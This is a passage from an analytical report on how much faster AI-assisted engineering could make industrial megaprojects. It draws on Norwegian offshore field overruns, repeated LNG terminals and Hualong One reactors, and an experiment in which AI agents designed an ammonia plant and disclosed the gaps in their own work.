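| 12 | 41 | 32 | 9 |
| 15 | 41 | 35 | 6 |
| 18 | 41 | 38 | 3 |
| 24 | 47 | 44 | 3 |

With slow equipment, the saving falls to three months, which is the desk work AI removed before the equipment was ordered. Finishing later drawings faster saves no more time because the project still has to wait for the machines. The three-month figure is the most uncertain part of the example. It assumes that bids and approvals take three of the first six months. If they took five, the saving would be one month, and if they took one, it would be five months.

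Mishra reports lead times for some equipment of 18 months before the pandemic and 24 now, which would put a plant in the last two rows. But crews need only 60 percent of the equipment to reach full speed, and simple vessels and pumps usually arrive sooner than large compressors. About 15 months may be more realistic for that 60 percent, if the crews can work around the missing machines.

The foundations may also limit how much time the project can save. In the original schedule, crews begin concrete work for the equipment around month 11 and have 13 months until pipe erection reaches full speed. If design took almost no time, they would get their drawings in month 6, when the vendor data arrive. If they still needed 13 months, pipe erection would reach full speed in month 19 instead of month 24, and the project would save five months.

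A reasonable central estimate of the saving for this schedule is five months, within a range of three to nine. That is 12 percent of the 41-month schedule, although designers are at work for about half of it. Engineering stops being the main constraint long before its duration reaches zero, so an AI system that only halved the design time might achieve a good part of the saving.

Faster engineering at the suppliers would help further. If they could return certified data on the day of the order, the foundation drawings would be ready in month 3 and pipe erection could reach full speed in month 16. The saving would rise to eight months, as long as the equipment took no more than 13 months to arrive and be erected. The isometric drawings would also be ready earlier, but this wouldn't help because the pipe would still arrive in month 9.

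The owner could get a similar benefit by ordering the main machines before FID. If the data for those machines were available when the EPC contract started, the foundations would no longer be the bottleneck, and the project could save the full nine months. But the owner would risk money on machines for a plant that might never go ahead. Cheap design makes early orders more valuable, since the designers could use the data as soon as they arrived, but it doesn't remove that risk.

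All these figures assume the contractor starts with a good front-end design, because the piping method allows only six months to order half the equipment. If the process is still changing or the site data are wrong, the contractor has to correct the specifications before suppliers can give firm prices. AI could rewrite the specifications quickly, but suppliers would have to price them again, and changes to machines already on order could delay manufacturing as well as design.

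## Norwegian offshore fields: what happens when front-end design is cut short

Norway's offshore oil and gas fields show how expensive poor front-end design can be, because their budgets are public. Every autumn, the government tells parliament how the cost of each field under development compares with the approved plan.

The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Project execution on the Norwegian continental shelf* (2020) uses these figures to review 66 developments that the authorities approved from 2007 to 2018. The directorate, now called the Norwegian Offshore Directorate, is the government agency that oversees the fields. Unlike IPA, it doesn't sell advice, but it has supervised companies' planning more closely since 2013, so it has some interest in finding that better planning works.

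### Costs and delays against the approved plan

When the owners of a Norwegian field reach FID, they submit a plan for development and operation to the government. The directorate compared each project's start date and latest cost with those in its plan. Owners normally want an 80 percent chance that the cost will end up within 20 percent of the estimate, so the directorate counts a project as on budget if its cost stays in that range.

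The planned budgets total about NOK 950 billion, or an average of NOK 14 billion (roughly $1.6 billion at the late-2019 exchange rate) per project. The average project here is therefore a megaproject, unlike in IPA's and the Construction Industry Institute's samples. Budgets range from NOK 1.5 billion for small subsea developments, which connect seabed wells to an existing platform, to almost NOK 130 billion for the first phase of the Johan Sverdrup field. The results come from the directorate's *Project execution on the NCS*.

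| | Approved 2007–12 | Approved 2013–18 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 36 | 30 | 66 |
| Change in total cost | +24% | −8% | +8% |
| Projects more than 20% over budget | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Average delay, subsea | 3 months | 2 months early | just under 2 months |
| Average delay, platforms | – | 3.5 months | just under 7 months |

The delay figures cover only completed projects, so they leave out Yme, which its owners abandoned when it was about four years late, and Martin Linge, which was still unfinished in 2020 and eventually started 54 months late. If about 15 platform projects had been completed by 2020, adding Martin Linge alone would raise their average delay from 7 months to 10.

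The improvement after 2012 may also be smaller than it looked. Johan Castberg, which the authorities approved in 2018, was within budget at the time of the review. By 2024, its cost had risen by more than 20 percent, according to Equinor (2024), the state-controlled operator of about half of the 66 projects.

Norway still does better than Britain. The directorate's *Project execution internationally* cites a British study in which 38 completed offshore projects were 10 months late on average and 35 percent over budget.

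### The case for finishing the front end

In 2013 the directorate reviewed five large projects for the Norwegian government, three of which had overrun badly on both time and cost. Several had such tight schedules that the owners started buying and building before FEED was finished, then had to make major design changes during construction. An official inquiry had described the same faults in 1999.

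The directorate credits the better results after 2012 partly to more detailed early work and partly to the fall in oil prices in 2014. Low prices led some owners to spend longer on planning, because their projects would otherwise have been unprofitable. They also left suppliers with spare staff and shipyards with spare room. Since both changes came at about the same time, comparing the two periods can't show how much the planning contributed.

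The directorate doesn't publish a score for how complete each design was, either. In *Project experience*, it bases its case for front-end work on the histories of individual projects and on what operators said in meetings. Operators whose projects went well tended to credit their own planning.

The subsea field Oda is one of the better examples. Low oil prices added about six months to internal approval at its operator, Spirit Energy, partly because the owners wanted a more mature design. Spirit made no changes after submitting the plan, and the field started five months early. If the plan would have been the same without the extra work, the project recovered nearly all of those six months. Better engineering didn't help with the reservoir, which held 30 percent less than expected.

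### Martin Linge

Martin Linge is a North Sea oil and gas field with a fixed platform and a storage ship. The French company Total planned the development and ran the project until Equinor took over in March 2018. In 2011, Total decided to power the platform by cable from the mainland. The owners had chosen a concept by October, and in January 2012 they submitted their development plan, with production due to start in December 2016.

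Front-end engineering design (FEED) wasn't finished. The plan listed power from shore as a risk because the design changes had come late and nobody had studied the solution in detail. It also included a warning that the process module might be too heavy for the available crane ships.

The modules became heavier, as feared, while estimates of what the cranes could safely lift fell. Total had intended to join the living quarters to the utility module on land, test them together and lift them in one piece. Instead, it had to install them separately and split the process module. Much of the work of connecting and testing the platform therefore moved offshore, where beds are limited and crews get less done.

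The French contractor Technip and the South Korean shipyard Samsung Heavy Industries had a joint contract to design and build the topsides, the part of the platform above the water. The engineering took far more hours than Total had estimated. Drawings came late, and the yard was busy with other projects, so the owners postponed the modules' departure from summer 2016 to summer 2017. In May 2017, an accident at the yard killed six people working on the project. The modules reached Norway in early 2018 and went offshore that July after inspections in Stavanger.

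Meanwhile, the cost estimate kept rising. In October 2017 it was NOK 41.3 billion, 42 percent above the plan, according to Hart Energy. A year later the increase was 59 percent, as Offshore Engineer's *Equinor's Martin Linge Field Costs Rise Again, Start-up Delayed* reports, and by the October 2019 budget it was 85 percent. The field started production in June 2021. Equinor's *Martin Linge officially opened today* (2022) puts the final cost at NOK 63 billion, twice the NOK 31.5 billion in the plan. More than half of the overrun therefore appeared after October 2017, when construction was supposed to be almost over.

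### How much of the delay came from the design?

The directorate describes the causes of the trouble but doesn't say how many months or kroner each one cost.

| Cause | Effect | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Power from shore added late | Design changes, higher cost | Unfinished design |
| Heavier modules, weaker cranes than expected | Modules split, testing moved offshore | Unfinished design and new information |
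| Engineering hours underestimated | Late drawings | Design, though many other projects had this problem |
| Competing projects at the yard | Slow construction | Yard |
| Accident and poor workmanship | Later departure, repairs offshore | Yard |
| Tight supplier market, wrong exchange-rate assumptions | Higher cost | Market |

The modules went offshore about 24 months later than planned. Work at the field then took 35 months instead of the planned seven or eight, which added about 27 more. Together these account for roughly 51 of the 54 months of delay.

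About 12 of the 24 months before the modules went offshore followed the accident and the discovery of quality problems, which had little to do with FEED. The other 12 had mixed causes, since both the late drawings and the crowded yard slowed construction. The 27 extra months offshore also had mixed causes, since the module weights had prevented testing on land and the yard had sent the modules off incomplete. In March 2020, a coronavirus infection on the platform temporarily stopped work, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *The national budget* (2020).

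Unfinished design could therefore have contributed to as many as 39 months of the delay. There is no good way to set a lower limit, because not everything that went wrong delayed the start. The storage ship and the living quarters, for example, were also very late but never held up the field.

### Johan Sverdrup

The first phase of Johan Sverdrup was a much larger project, with four platforms connected by bridges. Equinor, then called Statoil, worked on the concept throughout 2013 with the engineering contractor Aker Solutions and gave that company the FEED contract in December. In February 2014, Equinor announced its chosen concept, which already included power from shore (*Concept selection for the Johan Sverdrup field*, 2014).

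According to Aker Solutions' *Johan Sverdrup*, about 400 people worked on the front-end engineering design (FEED) and had finished two-thirds of it by August. They delivered it in 2014, before the owners submitted the development plan in February 2015.

| | Martin Linge | Johan Sverdrup phase 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Owners settle on one concept | By October 2011 | February 2014 |
| Plan submitted | January 2012 | February 2015 |
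| FEED at that point | Unfinished | Finished |
| Planned start | December 2016 | December 2019 |
| Actual start | June 2021 | October 2019 |
| Plan to production, planned (months) | 59 | 58 |
| Plan to production, actual (months) | 113 | 56 |
| Cost compared with plan | +100% | −24% |

Both plans allowed almost the same time for execution but differed in the front end. Sverdrup's owners took a year from choosing the concept to submitting the plan, while Martin Linge's took about three months. If Total had also needed a year, finishing FEED would have delayed the plan by about nine months. That would have been worthwhile if it had prevented even a quarter of the 39 months of delay to which design may have contributed.

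Sverdrup's FEED team also designed more than it needed, developing one version of the platforms for ordinary crane ships to install in several modules and another for a new ship, then under construction, that could lift a whole topside. Halfway through FEED, Equinor chose single lifts for three of the four topsides, which saved a lot of connecting and testing at sea. Equinor also kept a margin between the modules' expected weight and what the ship could lift. If design were nearly free, more owners could afford to keep a second option open.

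The comparison still has weaknesses. Equinor had much more experience in Norway than Total, and it built Sverdrup when suppliers were less busy. According to Hart Energy, it had also already moved the planned start back by a year, to the end of 2019, which made the target easier to beat. The plan was not obviously generous, though. Reuters' *Norway's Giant Johan Sverdrup Could Face Delays, Cost Overruns* (2015) reports that the directorate called it ambitious and expected production to start six months late.

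The comparison is more useful because Samsung also built two of Sverdrup's topsides. This time, Aker Solutions did the engineering and purchasing, and the yard only had to build. Operators told the directorate that Asian yards work efficiently once they have the drawings and equipment. Sverdrup's experience fits that view, although the yard may also have had fewer competing projects by then.

Some of Sverdrup's speed came from signing contracts early rather than from design. The ministry let the owners sign contracts worth NOK 37.9 billion before it approved the plan, with about NOK 2.5 billion at risk if approval didn't come, according to Stortinget's *Innstilling fra energi- og miljøkomiteen om Norges største industriprosjekt*. Aker Solutions got its detailed engineering contract in January 2015, seven months before final approval.

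### Less design or faster design

Martin Linge's owners saved time at the start by leaving design work undone, and probably lost much more time later. The later trouble came from what the designers didn't know, so completing the same design work faster wouldn't have caused it. If AI had let Total finish FEED in three months, the owners could have submitted their plan on the same date with the power supply worked out and the modules' weight calculated.

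A very fast FEED could miss something, because some information becomes available only with time. Estimates of crane capacity fell after Total submitted its plan, so a design complete in January 2012 would have used the old figures. Equinor could consider single lifts only because a shipyard was building the new vessel. Owners also need time to argue about a concept and change their minds, and some of the best design changes come from those arguments.

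On the other hand, faster design makes it easier to act on late information. In the 2013 review, the directorate found that some project teams ignored important new information because using it would have meant restarting FEED and delaying the project. If FEED had taken a week, they would have had little reason to ignore it.

The Norwegian data can't separate the effects of doing less design from the effects of doing it faster. Human engineers did the design work on all of these projects, so a team that cut months from FEED usually cut work from it too. IPA's comparison of low-carbon projects has the same problem, because the teams in a hurry also had poorer project definition. A proper test would compare projects whose designs were equally complete but took very different amounts of time, and the directorate publishes neither the duration nor the completeness of each FEED.

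Sverdrup's budget was almost four times Martin Linge's, yet its team finished FEED in about a year by using 400 people, apparently without harming the result. This is only one project, however, and work on four platforms is easier to divide among many engineers than work on one.

A more recent group of projects may be a poor test of rushed planning. After the pandemic began, Norway offered tax relief to fields whose owners submitted plans by the end of 2022, and companies submitted 13 plans that year, according to Petro.no's *PUD-rushet gir investeringer på 300 milliarder kroner*. Offshore Engineer's *Aker BP's Yggdrasil, Valhall-Fenris Costs Surge* (2025) reports that by October 2025 the cost estimate for Yggdrasil, the largest of these projects, had risen 32 percent in a year. The operator, Aker BP, blames exchange rates, inflation, extra labor and the addition of another discovery to the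 project. So many owners placing orders at once may also have pushed prices up, which would make it hard to isolate the effect of hurried design.

### Could better design shorten construction?

The directorate advises companies to finish detailed engineering before fabrication starts, because crews who build from incomplete drawings are more likely to make mistakes and have to redo work. Few contractors have time to follow this advice. In the 41-month schedule based on Baron's method, pipe fabrication starts in month 18 with engineering 80 percent complete. Waiting for engineering to finish, around month 21, would delay pipe fabrication by about three months and the concrete foundations, which start around month 11, by about ten.

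If design took almost no time, the pipe drawings in that schedule would be ready in month 8, a month before the pipe arrives. The contractor could then follow the directorate's advice for piping without losing any time. This would reduce rework, on top of the months saved by starting earlier.

The average delays suggest how large that benefit could be. Platform projects started just under 7 months late, or about 10 months with Martin Linge included. Yards, suppliers and the weather caused some of that delay, so better drawings could not have prevented all of it. If design problems caused a third to a half of the delay, which is a guess, eliminating them would save two to five months per platform. The saving could be larger if owners had already allowed for some rework in their original plans.

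Offshore, time savings are less predictable because crews do much of the heavy installation between April and September. A platform that leaves the yard a little late can miss the summer and start production a year late. Suppose better drawings get a platform ready four months sooner. If it would otherwise have been ready in November and waited until April, crews can now install it in July, nine months earlier. If it would have been ready in June, it is now ready in February but has to wait until April, so the owner gains only two months.

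## Repeated designs: a modular gas terminal and a reactor series

Some owners have built megaprojects with far less new design than usual by repeating a plant they had built before. Most of the drawings, calculations and specifications for a repeat plant already exist, so its schedule is a rough guide to how long a project takes when design requires little labor. If design delayed the original plant by a year, the copy should take about a year less, if nothing else has changed.

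Two series of large plants, gas liquefaction terminals in Louisiana and China's Hualong One nuclear reactors, have public dates for most of their milestones.

### Venture Global's terminals

A liquefaction plant cools natural gas into liquefied natural gas (LNG) in production lines called trains. Conventional terminals have a few large trains, but the US company Venture Global uses many small ones. Its first terminal, Calcasieu Pass, has 18 modular units in nine blocks and can produce 10 million tonnes of LNG a year, according to LNG Prime. That is less than 0.6 million tonnes per unit. Crews install the modules as they arrive, one after another, so the first blocks can produce LNG before the rest are in place.

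Plaquemines, the second terminal, repeats the design with 36 trains in two phases. CP2, the third, is next to Calcasieu Pass. The export permits in the table cover sales to countries without a free-trade agreement with the United States, and the docket numbers show the year of each application. These dates come from Venture Global's *Semi-annual Status Report* (2026) on Calcasieu Pass and from similar filings on Plaquemines and CP2.

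| | Calcasieu Pass | Plaquemines phase 1 | CP2 phase 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export application | 2013–15 | 2016 | 2021 |
| Export permit | March 2019 | October 2019 | October 2025 |
| FID | August 2019 | May 2022 | July 2025 |
| First LNG | January 2022 | December 2024 | July 2027 (expected) |
| Commercial operation | April 2025 | October 2026 | Third quarter of 2029 (target) |
| FID to first LNG | 29 months | 31 months | 24 months (expected) |
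| FID to commercial operation | 68 months | 53 months | About 49 months (target) |

Plaquemines reused the Calcasieu Pass design but took at least as long to produce its first LNG. Its first phase is a third larger, which may have added some time, but a terminal can start producing with only its first few trains. Calcasieu Pass was also built under harder conditions, as Venture Global reports that two hurricanes and the pandemic disrupted the work.

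Design labor may not have delayed Calcasieu Pass. Its designers could reuse one train design 18 times within the plant, and they may have finished much of the work before the final investment decision (FID). If so, Plaquemines could save little time by reusing the design.

CP2 may be faster. In October 2025, Venture Global (2025) was aiming for first LNG in late 2027. A year later, its chief executive, Mike Sabel, expected the plant to begin starting up in July 2027 (Blum, 2026). If that forecast holds, startup will begin 24 months after FID, five fewer than at Calcasieu Pass. Counting from FID makes CP2 look slightly faster than it is, because the company planned to start construction on site as soon as it had federal approval in May 2025, two months before FID (Paul and Weber, 2025).

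### Comparison with other terminals

Terminals with large conventional trains have usually taken longer to produce their first LNG. Sabine Pass took about 43 months from its FID in 2012, and Cameron LNG took about 57 months from its FID in 2014. Both Louisiana terminals already had storage tanks and docks from their earlier use as import terminals. Venture Global's two completed projects were 12 to 28 months faster.

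Repetition can't explain this gap, because Calcasieu Pass was already that fast when the design was new. Small trains and factory work are more likely reasons. First LNG is also an easier milestone for a plant with small trains, since one of the nine blocks at Calcasieu Pass is 11 percent of its capacity, while one of Cameron's three trains is a third.

Another US project reached first LNG just as quickly with a different design. Cheniere's Corpus Christi Stage 3 in Texas has seven trains that add roughly 10 million tonnes a year to an existing terminal. According to MarineLink's *Cheniere Exports 5,000th LNG Cargo* (2026), the contractor, Bechtel, got full notice to proceed in June 2022, and the first train produced LNG 30 months later, in December 2024. Bechtel handed over the last train in August 2026, 50 months after the notice. At about 1.4 million tonnes a year each, these trains are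 also much smaller than conventional ones, which again suggests that train size matters more than whether the owner has built the same plant before.

### The long commissioning

Plaquemines took 15 months less than Calcasieu Pass to reach commercial operation. All of the time saved came from commissioning after first LNG, which fell from almost 39 months to 22. Some of that may reflect experience with the design. Venture Global blames part of the delay at Calcasieu Pass on manufacturing faults in the power plant's steam generators, and a company building a second terminal has the chance to avoid such faults.

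However, the end of commissioning is a poor measure of when the plant was physically ready. Until commissioning ended, Venture Global could sell its LNG at market prices. Afterwards, it had to supply its long-term customers at much lower contract prices. Regulators had allowed the first four blocks at Calcasieu Pass to enter commercial service in May 2022, but according to S&P Global (2023) none had done so by March 2023. Several customers took the company to arbitration. Argus Media (2025) reports that commercial operation began on the last day before the company could have lost control of the project under its loan terms.

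The company had the same incentive at Plaquemines. It had planned 24 months of commissioning there, according to Argus Media (2024). *Venture Global Begins Supplying Plaquemines Customers Under Long-Term LNG Contracts* (Williams, 2026) reports that European gas prices were around $34 per million British thermal units when commissioning ended, well above the contract prices. The 15-month improvement could therefore have come from better equipment, experienced crews or commercial decisions, and there is no way to tell how much came from having a finished design.

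### Permits for a repeated terminal

Permits took years even when the design was familiar. Venture Global waited three to four years for its export permit at Plaquemines and about four at CP2, although CP2 is next to a terminal that was already operating. The CP2 permit was still being challenged in court in April 2026, when Venture Global filed its status report.

Plaquemines then took 31 months to get from its export permit to FID, compared with five months at Calcasieu Pass. The company already had a design, so it was probably waiting for customers and lenders, as on Alaska LNG.

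### The Hualong One reactors

The Hualong One is a Chinese pressurized water reactor that produces about 1,100 megawatts. Two state-controlled companies, China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) and China General Nuclear (CGN), build it. Construction officially starts with first concrete, when crews pour the base of the reactor building. The hot tests come near the end and check that the systems work together before the operator loads any fuel.

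CNNC built the first unit, Fuqing 5. World Nuclear News' *First Hualong One begins commercial operation* gives its main dates, and later articles by the same outlet cover most of the units that followed. The last column shows the time from first concrete to the end of hot tests, where both dates are available.

| Unit | Builder | First concrete | Commercial operation | Total months | Months to end of hot tests |
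|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuqing 5 | CNNC | May 2015 | January 2021 | 69 | 58 |
| Fuqing 6 | CNNC | December 2015 | About March 2022 | 75 | – |
| Zhangzhou 1 | CNNC | October 2019 | January 2025 | 63 | – |
| Taipingling 1 | CGN | December 2019 | April 2026 | 76 | 57 |
| Zhangzhou 2 | CNNC | September 2020 | January 2026 | 64 | – |
| Taipingling 2 | CGN | October 2020 | August 2026 | 70 | 57 |
| San'ao 1 | CGN | December 2020 | April 2026 | 64 | 54 |

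Zhangzhou 1 was the fastest, taking six months (9 percent) less than Fuqing 5, the original. But the six later units took 69 months on average, the same as Fuqing 5. Fuqing 6 is hardly a repeat, because its construction began only seven months after Fuqing 5's. Without it, the average falls to 67 months.

The table doesn't include every Hualong One. By late 2024, 33 were operating or under construction, according to World Nuclear News' *First Zhangzhou unit begins supplying power*. CGN has its own demonstration units at Fangchenggang, so Fuqing 5 is a less direct baseline for CGN's reactors than for CNNC's.

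### What became shorter and what did not

The last stage of commissioning, from first criticality (the start of a sustained chain reaction) to commercial operation, became shorter, but by two months at most. Fuqing 5 took 101 days. Zhangzhou 1 took 55, by the dates in World Nuclear Association's *Zhangzhou 1*, and Zhangzhou 2 took 59. Taipingling 2 took 39, according to World Nuclear News' *New Chinese reactors reach start-up milestones*. Operators who have already started one reactor know what to expect from the next, and regulators may be more comfortable with it too.

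CNNC saved the remaining four to five months on Zhangzhou 1 before first criticality, possibly through finished drawings, more experienced crews or faster equipment deliveries.

Construction time changed little on the other units. The three CGN reactors finished hot tests after 54 to 57 months, compared with 58 for Fuqing 5. The remaining steps took about ten months at San'ao 1 but 19 at Taipingling 1, which made Taipingling 1 the slowest unit in the table. It finished hot tests in September 2024, but CGN began loading fuel only around the end of 2025, according to NucNet's *China Begins Loading Fuel At Two New Hualong One Nuclear Plants* (2026). Taipingling 2 waited about nine months after its hot tests for an operating license. The reports don't explain these waits, but ordinary construction drawings are unlikely to be the cause, since both units had already passed their hot tests.

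Changjiang 3 is the best test of a finished design, because it is the only repeat in the table whose construction began after Fuqing 5 had entered service. Construction started in March 2021, and the reactor reached the grid 64 to 65 months later, in August 2026. Fuqing 5 took 67 months to reach the same point, based on the dates in World Nuclear Association (2020), so the saving was only two to three months even with a complete reference plant.

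The builders don't seem to have expected much more. The planned construction period for Changjiang 3 and 4 was 60 months, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Zhangzhou 1 and 2 were due to enter commercial operation in 2024 and 2025 (World Nuclear News' *Zhangzhou unit 2 construction starts*), and each did so on the first day of the following year. So repetition may have made the Zhangzhou schedules predictable without making them much shorter.

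That is still an achievement in the nuclear industry, where the median schedule slip is 65 percent, according to Independent Project Analysis' *Weak Project Systems Imperil Next Generation Nuclear Projects* (2021). Merrow mainly blames utilities that build a megaproject once a decade or less and never develop the organization to manage one. CNNC and CGN build reactors continuously, so their experience as owners may explain their reliability as much as the repeated design does.

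### Approval of repeat reactors

Repetition did not obviously shorten the time before first concrete either. Fuqing 5 started construction about a month after China's State Council gave its final approval. San'ao 1 took about four months, and its builders were evidently ready and waiting for the construction permit, since they poured concrete the day after they got it (World Nuclear News' *First unit at San'ao enters commercial operation* (2026)).

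Later units at the same sites took longer to get from State Council approval to first concrete. The gap was about 17 months for Zhangzhou 3, 18 for Taipingling 3 and 16 for San'ao 3. CNNC had issued the environmental assessment for Zhangzhou 3 and 4 in October 2020, more than three years before work began, according to World Nuclear News' *Construction starts on second phase of Zhangzhou plant*. Construction did not start immediately even though the design already existed and the company already knew the site. The longer gap doesn't necessarily mean the whole process has slowed down, because the State Council may now approve projects at an earlier stage of preparation.

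### Projects built from standardized equipment

A project with little new design should also have a shorter front end, and IPA has looked at businesses that depend on a short one. Suppliers of industrial gases, wind farms and some pipelines often have to make a binding bid before they have finished choosing the project's scope. IPA calls these early-commitment projects. The supplier typically commits between the end of FEL 1 and the middle of FEL 2, whereas most industrial owners wait until the scope is complete.

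Wertz (2022), in *Mitigating Risks of Early Commitment in New Energy Projects*, reports that fully standardized equipment typically makes up 60 to 80 percent of the cost of a new energy project. Standardized design lets teams move through front-end loading (FEL) "much more quickly" than on traditional projects, though Wertz gives no durations.

The companies save time by doing much of the work before a particular project exists, including most of the technology evaluation and the choice of suppliers. They start the remaining activities about one stage earlier, such as investigating the site in FEL 1 instead of FEL 2. Wertz distinguishes this from fast-tracking, in which teams leave out definition work to start construction sooner, and warns that early commitments without a standardized scope are likely to fail.

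The other 20 to 40 percent of the cost, or $200 million to $400 million on a $1 billion plant, still needs attention on every project. Teams have to learn about the soil and groundwater, permits, local-content rules, and routes for bringing in materials. Wertz considers site problems the one thing that could kill the project, because a company can't standardize them.

A standardized project also has suppliers that have made its equipment before and are bound to deliver it if the company wins the bid. An AI system could produce equally complete drawings in a day, but its new design would lack such suppliers, and the owner would still have to find factories with free capacity and agree on prices.

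### How good is the test?

Repeated designs can overstate or understate the benefit of nearly free design. They overstate it because a repeat project has more experienced people as well as finished drawings. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Komanoff in which nuclear construction time fell by 7 percent each time an engineering firm doubled the number of plants it had built. At that rate, one doubling would cut Fuqing 5's 69 months to 64. That is most of the improvement at Zhangzhou 1, so experience, rather than finished drawings, might explain most of it.

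Suppliers also learn from repetition, and a repeat order can avoid the wait for vendor data. If the owner buys the same compressor again, the plant designers already know its weight and where its connections are. This is an advantage of repeating a plant over having AI design a new one.

Other differences work in the opposite direction. A repeated plant still needs foundations for different soil, connections to the local grid or pipeline, and changes to meet new rules. Human engineers did this work at the usual speed on these plants, but capable AI would do it faster. The later reactors were also under construction throughout the pandemic, which reached Fuqing 5 only in its final year of construction. If the pandemic slowed the later reactors, it may have hidden part of the benefit of repetition.

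The original plants also reused some design work. The Hualong One combines elements of earlier CNNC and CGN designs, according to Nuclear News' *China's second Hualong One reactor starts commercial operation*. Its designers did much of their work before first concrete, so comparing construction times leaves out any savings the copies made before that point. At Calcasieu Pass, the repeated trains had already reduced the amount of design.

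Fuqing 5 also went well for a first unit, which left less room for improvement. Forsyth and colleagues model two US reactors from 1987, a well-run project that takes 72 months and a more typical one that takes 98. They attribute 48 percent of the typical project's extra cost to rework, some of which was needed because construction began before the design was complete. Finished drawings might save much more time on a badly prepared project like the typical one than they did on the Hualong One.

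The gas terminals are especially hard to interpret because factory construction moves work from a crowded site to a workshop and lets work proceed in both places at once. Cheap design could help more owners build this way, since engineers have to divide a plant into modules that a ship can carry and a crane can lift. An AI system might also find a layout that is quicker to build, whereas a copy repeats the slow features of the original. These benefits would come from better design rather than faster drafting, and a repeated plant can't show how large they might be.

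### A lower limit on duration

Completed gas terminals with small trains suggest a lower limit of about 30 months from FID to first LNG, or 24 if CP2 meets its forecast. The whole plant takes longer. Plaquemines took 53 months to bring its first phase into commercial operation, but Venture Global had a financial reason to take its time. Corpus Christi Stage 3, which wasn't a copy of a Venture Global plant, took 50 months to complete all seven trains. Around four years is a reasonable estimate for a full terminal of this type.

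A large reactor takes at least about five years to build, counting from first concrete. The fastest Hualong One in the table took 63 months, and the builders of Changjiang planned for 60. Eliminating the wait between hot tests and fuel loading would shorten the slower builds, but even San'ao 1 did not finish its hot tests until 54 months after first concrete.

These are the best results a ready-made design has achieved with current construction methods, suppliers and regulators. A project could beat them by using more crews, doing more of the work in factories or getting its license sooner. They also exclude the years before construction. CP2 repeats an existing design beside an existing terminal, but it would still take about six years from its export application to first LNG, with only the last two after FID.

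## AI in plant engineering: time savings reported so far

For a new plant, unlike a repeated one, AI would have to produce drawings that engineers trust enough to build from.

The best evidence would come from a trial in which teams design the same plant with and without AI. Schweidtmann (2026) writes in *ChemE-as-Code* that controlled comparisons with engineers on process design and hazard studies are still being prepared. For now, the most useful evidence comes from research experiments with published errors, followed by companies' measurements from their own pilots, which outsiders can't check, and then by general statements that a tool saves time.

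### An ammonia plant designed in 28 hours

Artur Schweidtmann, a chemical engineer at Delft University of Technology, built an open-source system in which AI agents design a plant by editing linked files that hold the flowsheet, piping diagrams, equipment list, layout and hazard study. The agents use ordinary engineering software for the calculations. A program then checks the files against 466 rules (for example, every instrument on a diagram must also appear in the instrument list), and the agents correct any violations it finds.

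In October 2026, agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 designed a plant to make 1,500 tonnes of ammonia a day from natural gas. The concept took 40 minutes and the engineering about 27 hours. Schweidtmann intervened eight times during the engineering, counting the original instructions, mostly to set budgets and make decisions that the agents had escalated. The design sessions cost $224 in fees, about the same as two hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. That figure excludes Schweidtmann's time and the fees for the agent that coordinated the others.

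| Task | What the agents produced | Fees | A remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process simulation | Working simulation of the whole plant | $30 | Several reactors and separators use assumed performance |
| Piping and instrumentation diagrams | 14 sheets | $35 | No independent engineer has reviewed them |
| Layout and cost estimate | 3D model with pipe routes, list of materials, early estimate | $90 | The estimate uses published cost formulas |
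| Hazard study | Possible failures, safeguards and risk ratings | $12 | No team has met to review it |
| Equipment data sheets | A sheet for each item | $8 | The furnace's heat duty differs from the flowsheet |
| Relief valves | Cases in which each valve must open | $7 | Three of eight valves lack a required capacity |

In one scenario from the hazard study, a temperature controller on the main furnace reads too low, the furnace overheats and its tubes burst. The agents proposed a separate shutdown system that measures the tubes' temperature. The cost estimate is in a class that companies normally use for feasibility studies, which is much rougher than a FEED estimate.

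The design's energy use is close to the published range for efficient plants. But ammonia production is among the best-documented processes in chemical engineering, so the agents may do worse on a new one. Other agents reviewed the work, recorded 93 problems and sent it back 13 times. For example, the design had no plan for a burst tube in heat exchangers with very different pressures on their two sides. Reviewing and fixing the design accounted for between a quarter and a half of the design cost, depending on how one counts the final corrections.

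The package contains roughly what a contractor's designers produce in the first three months of the 41-month schedule based on Baron's method. A usable first draft in days would let a contractor order equipment earlier, but no one will know whether this draft is usable until independent engineers examine it.

### Errors that the checks missed

Schweidtmann also tested whether the automatic checks catch mistakes. A separate agent, which had not seen the rules, planted 12 faults one at a time. The checks identified four. Five triggered only a general notice that something had changed or was out of date, and three triggered nothing.

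The checks missed a relief valve set above its vessel's design pressure, so the vessel could be overpressured before the valve opened. They also missed ordinary carbon steel in a drum at −33 °C, where it can become brittle. Schweidtmann could write a rule for each of these faults, but there would always be others nobody had thought of. The test covers only the fixed rules, and an AI reviewer or a human engineer reading the same files might have caught more. Twelve faults are also too few for a reliable error rate.

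In another test, an agent had to raise the plant's capacity by 20 percent. It took 49 minutes and changed 128 of the 161 files that another agent had expected to need attention. The simulation worked at the new capacity, and the checks found no errors. But the agent had not enlarged any pipes or equipment, and it counted 36 lines where the flow was now too fast. It disclosed both problems in its report and warned readers not to trust its costs. Schweidtmann thinks the tight budget may have contributed.

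This ability, if complete, could have helped the Norwegian project teams that ignored new information because they wanted to avoid restarting FEED. It could be dangerous if incomplete, because a manager might see no reported errors, take that as approval, and order pipe in the old sizes.

### Flowsheets, schedules and drawing reviews

Other tools automate one task at a time. *Text-to-flowsheet* (Laub, Bosetti and Bardow, 2026) turns a written description of a process into a flowsheet and a simulation. According to Schweidtmann, Laub and colleagues compared the results with flowsheets from 50 experts. *Sketch2Simulation* (2026) starts from a process diagram instead. In both cases someone has already chosen the process, so the tools save the work of drawing and entering it, but not of deciding what to build.

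*Using AI to generate and iterate schedules based on scope documents* (Cardoso, Borowiec and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the software company nPlan that drafts construction schedules. The tool reads a request for proposals, extracts the relevant facts, divides the job into tasks and links them in order. On documents for an American highway upgrade, this took about 10 minutes, and the tool found all the relevant facts that human reviewers had found. However, it ignored limits on crews and equipment, so some of the float (spare time) in its schedules may not exist. The test was an internal experiment, and in 2025 nPlan expected it would be at least two years before anyone delivered a real project with such a schedule.

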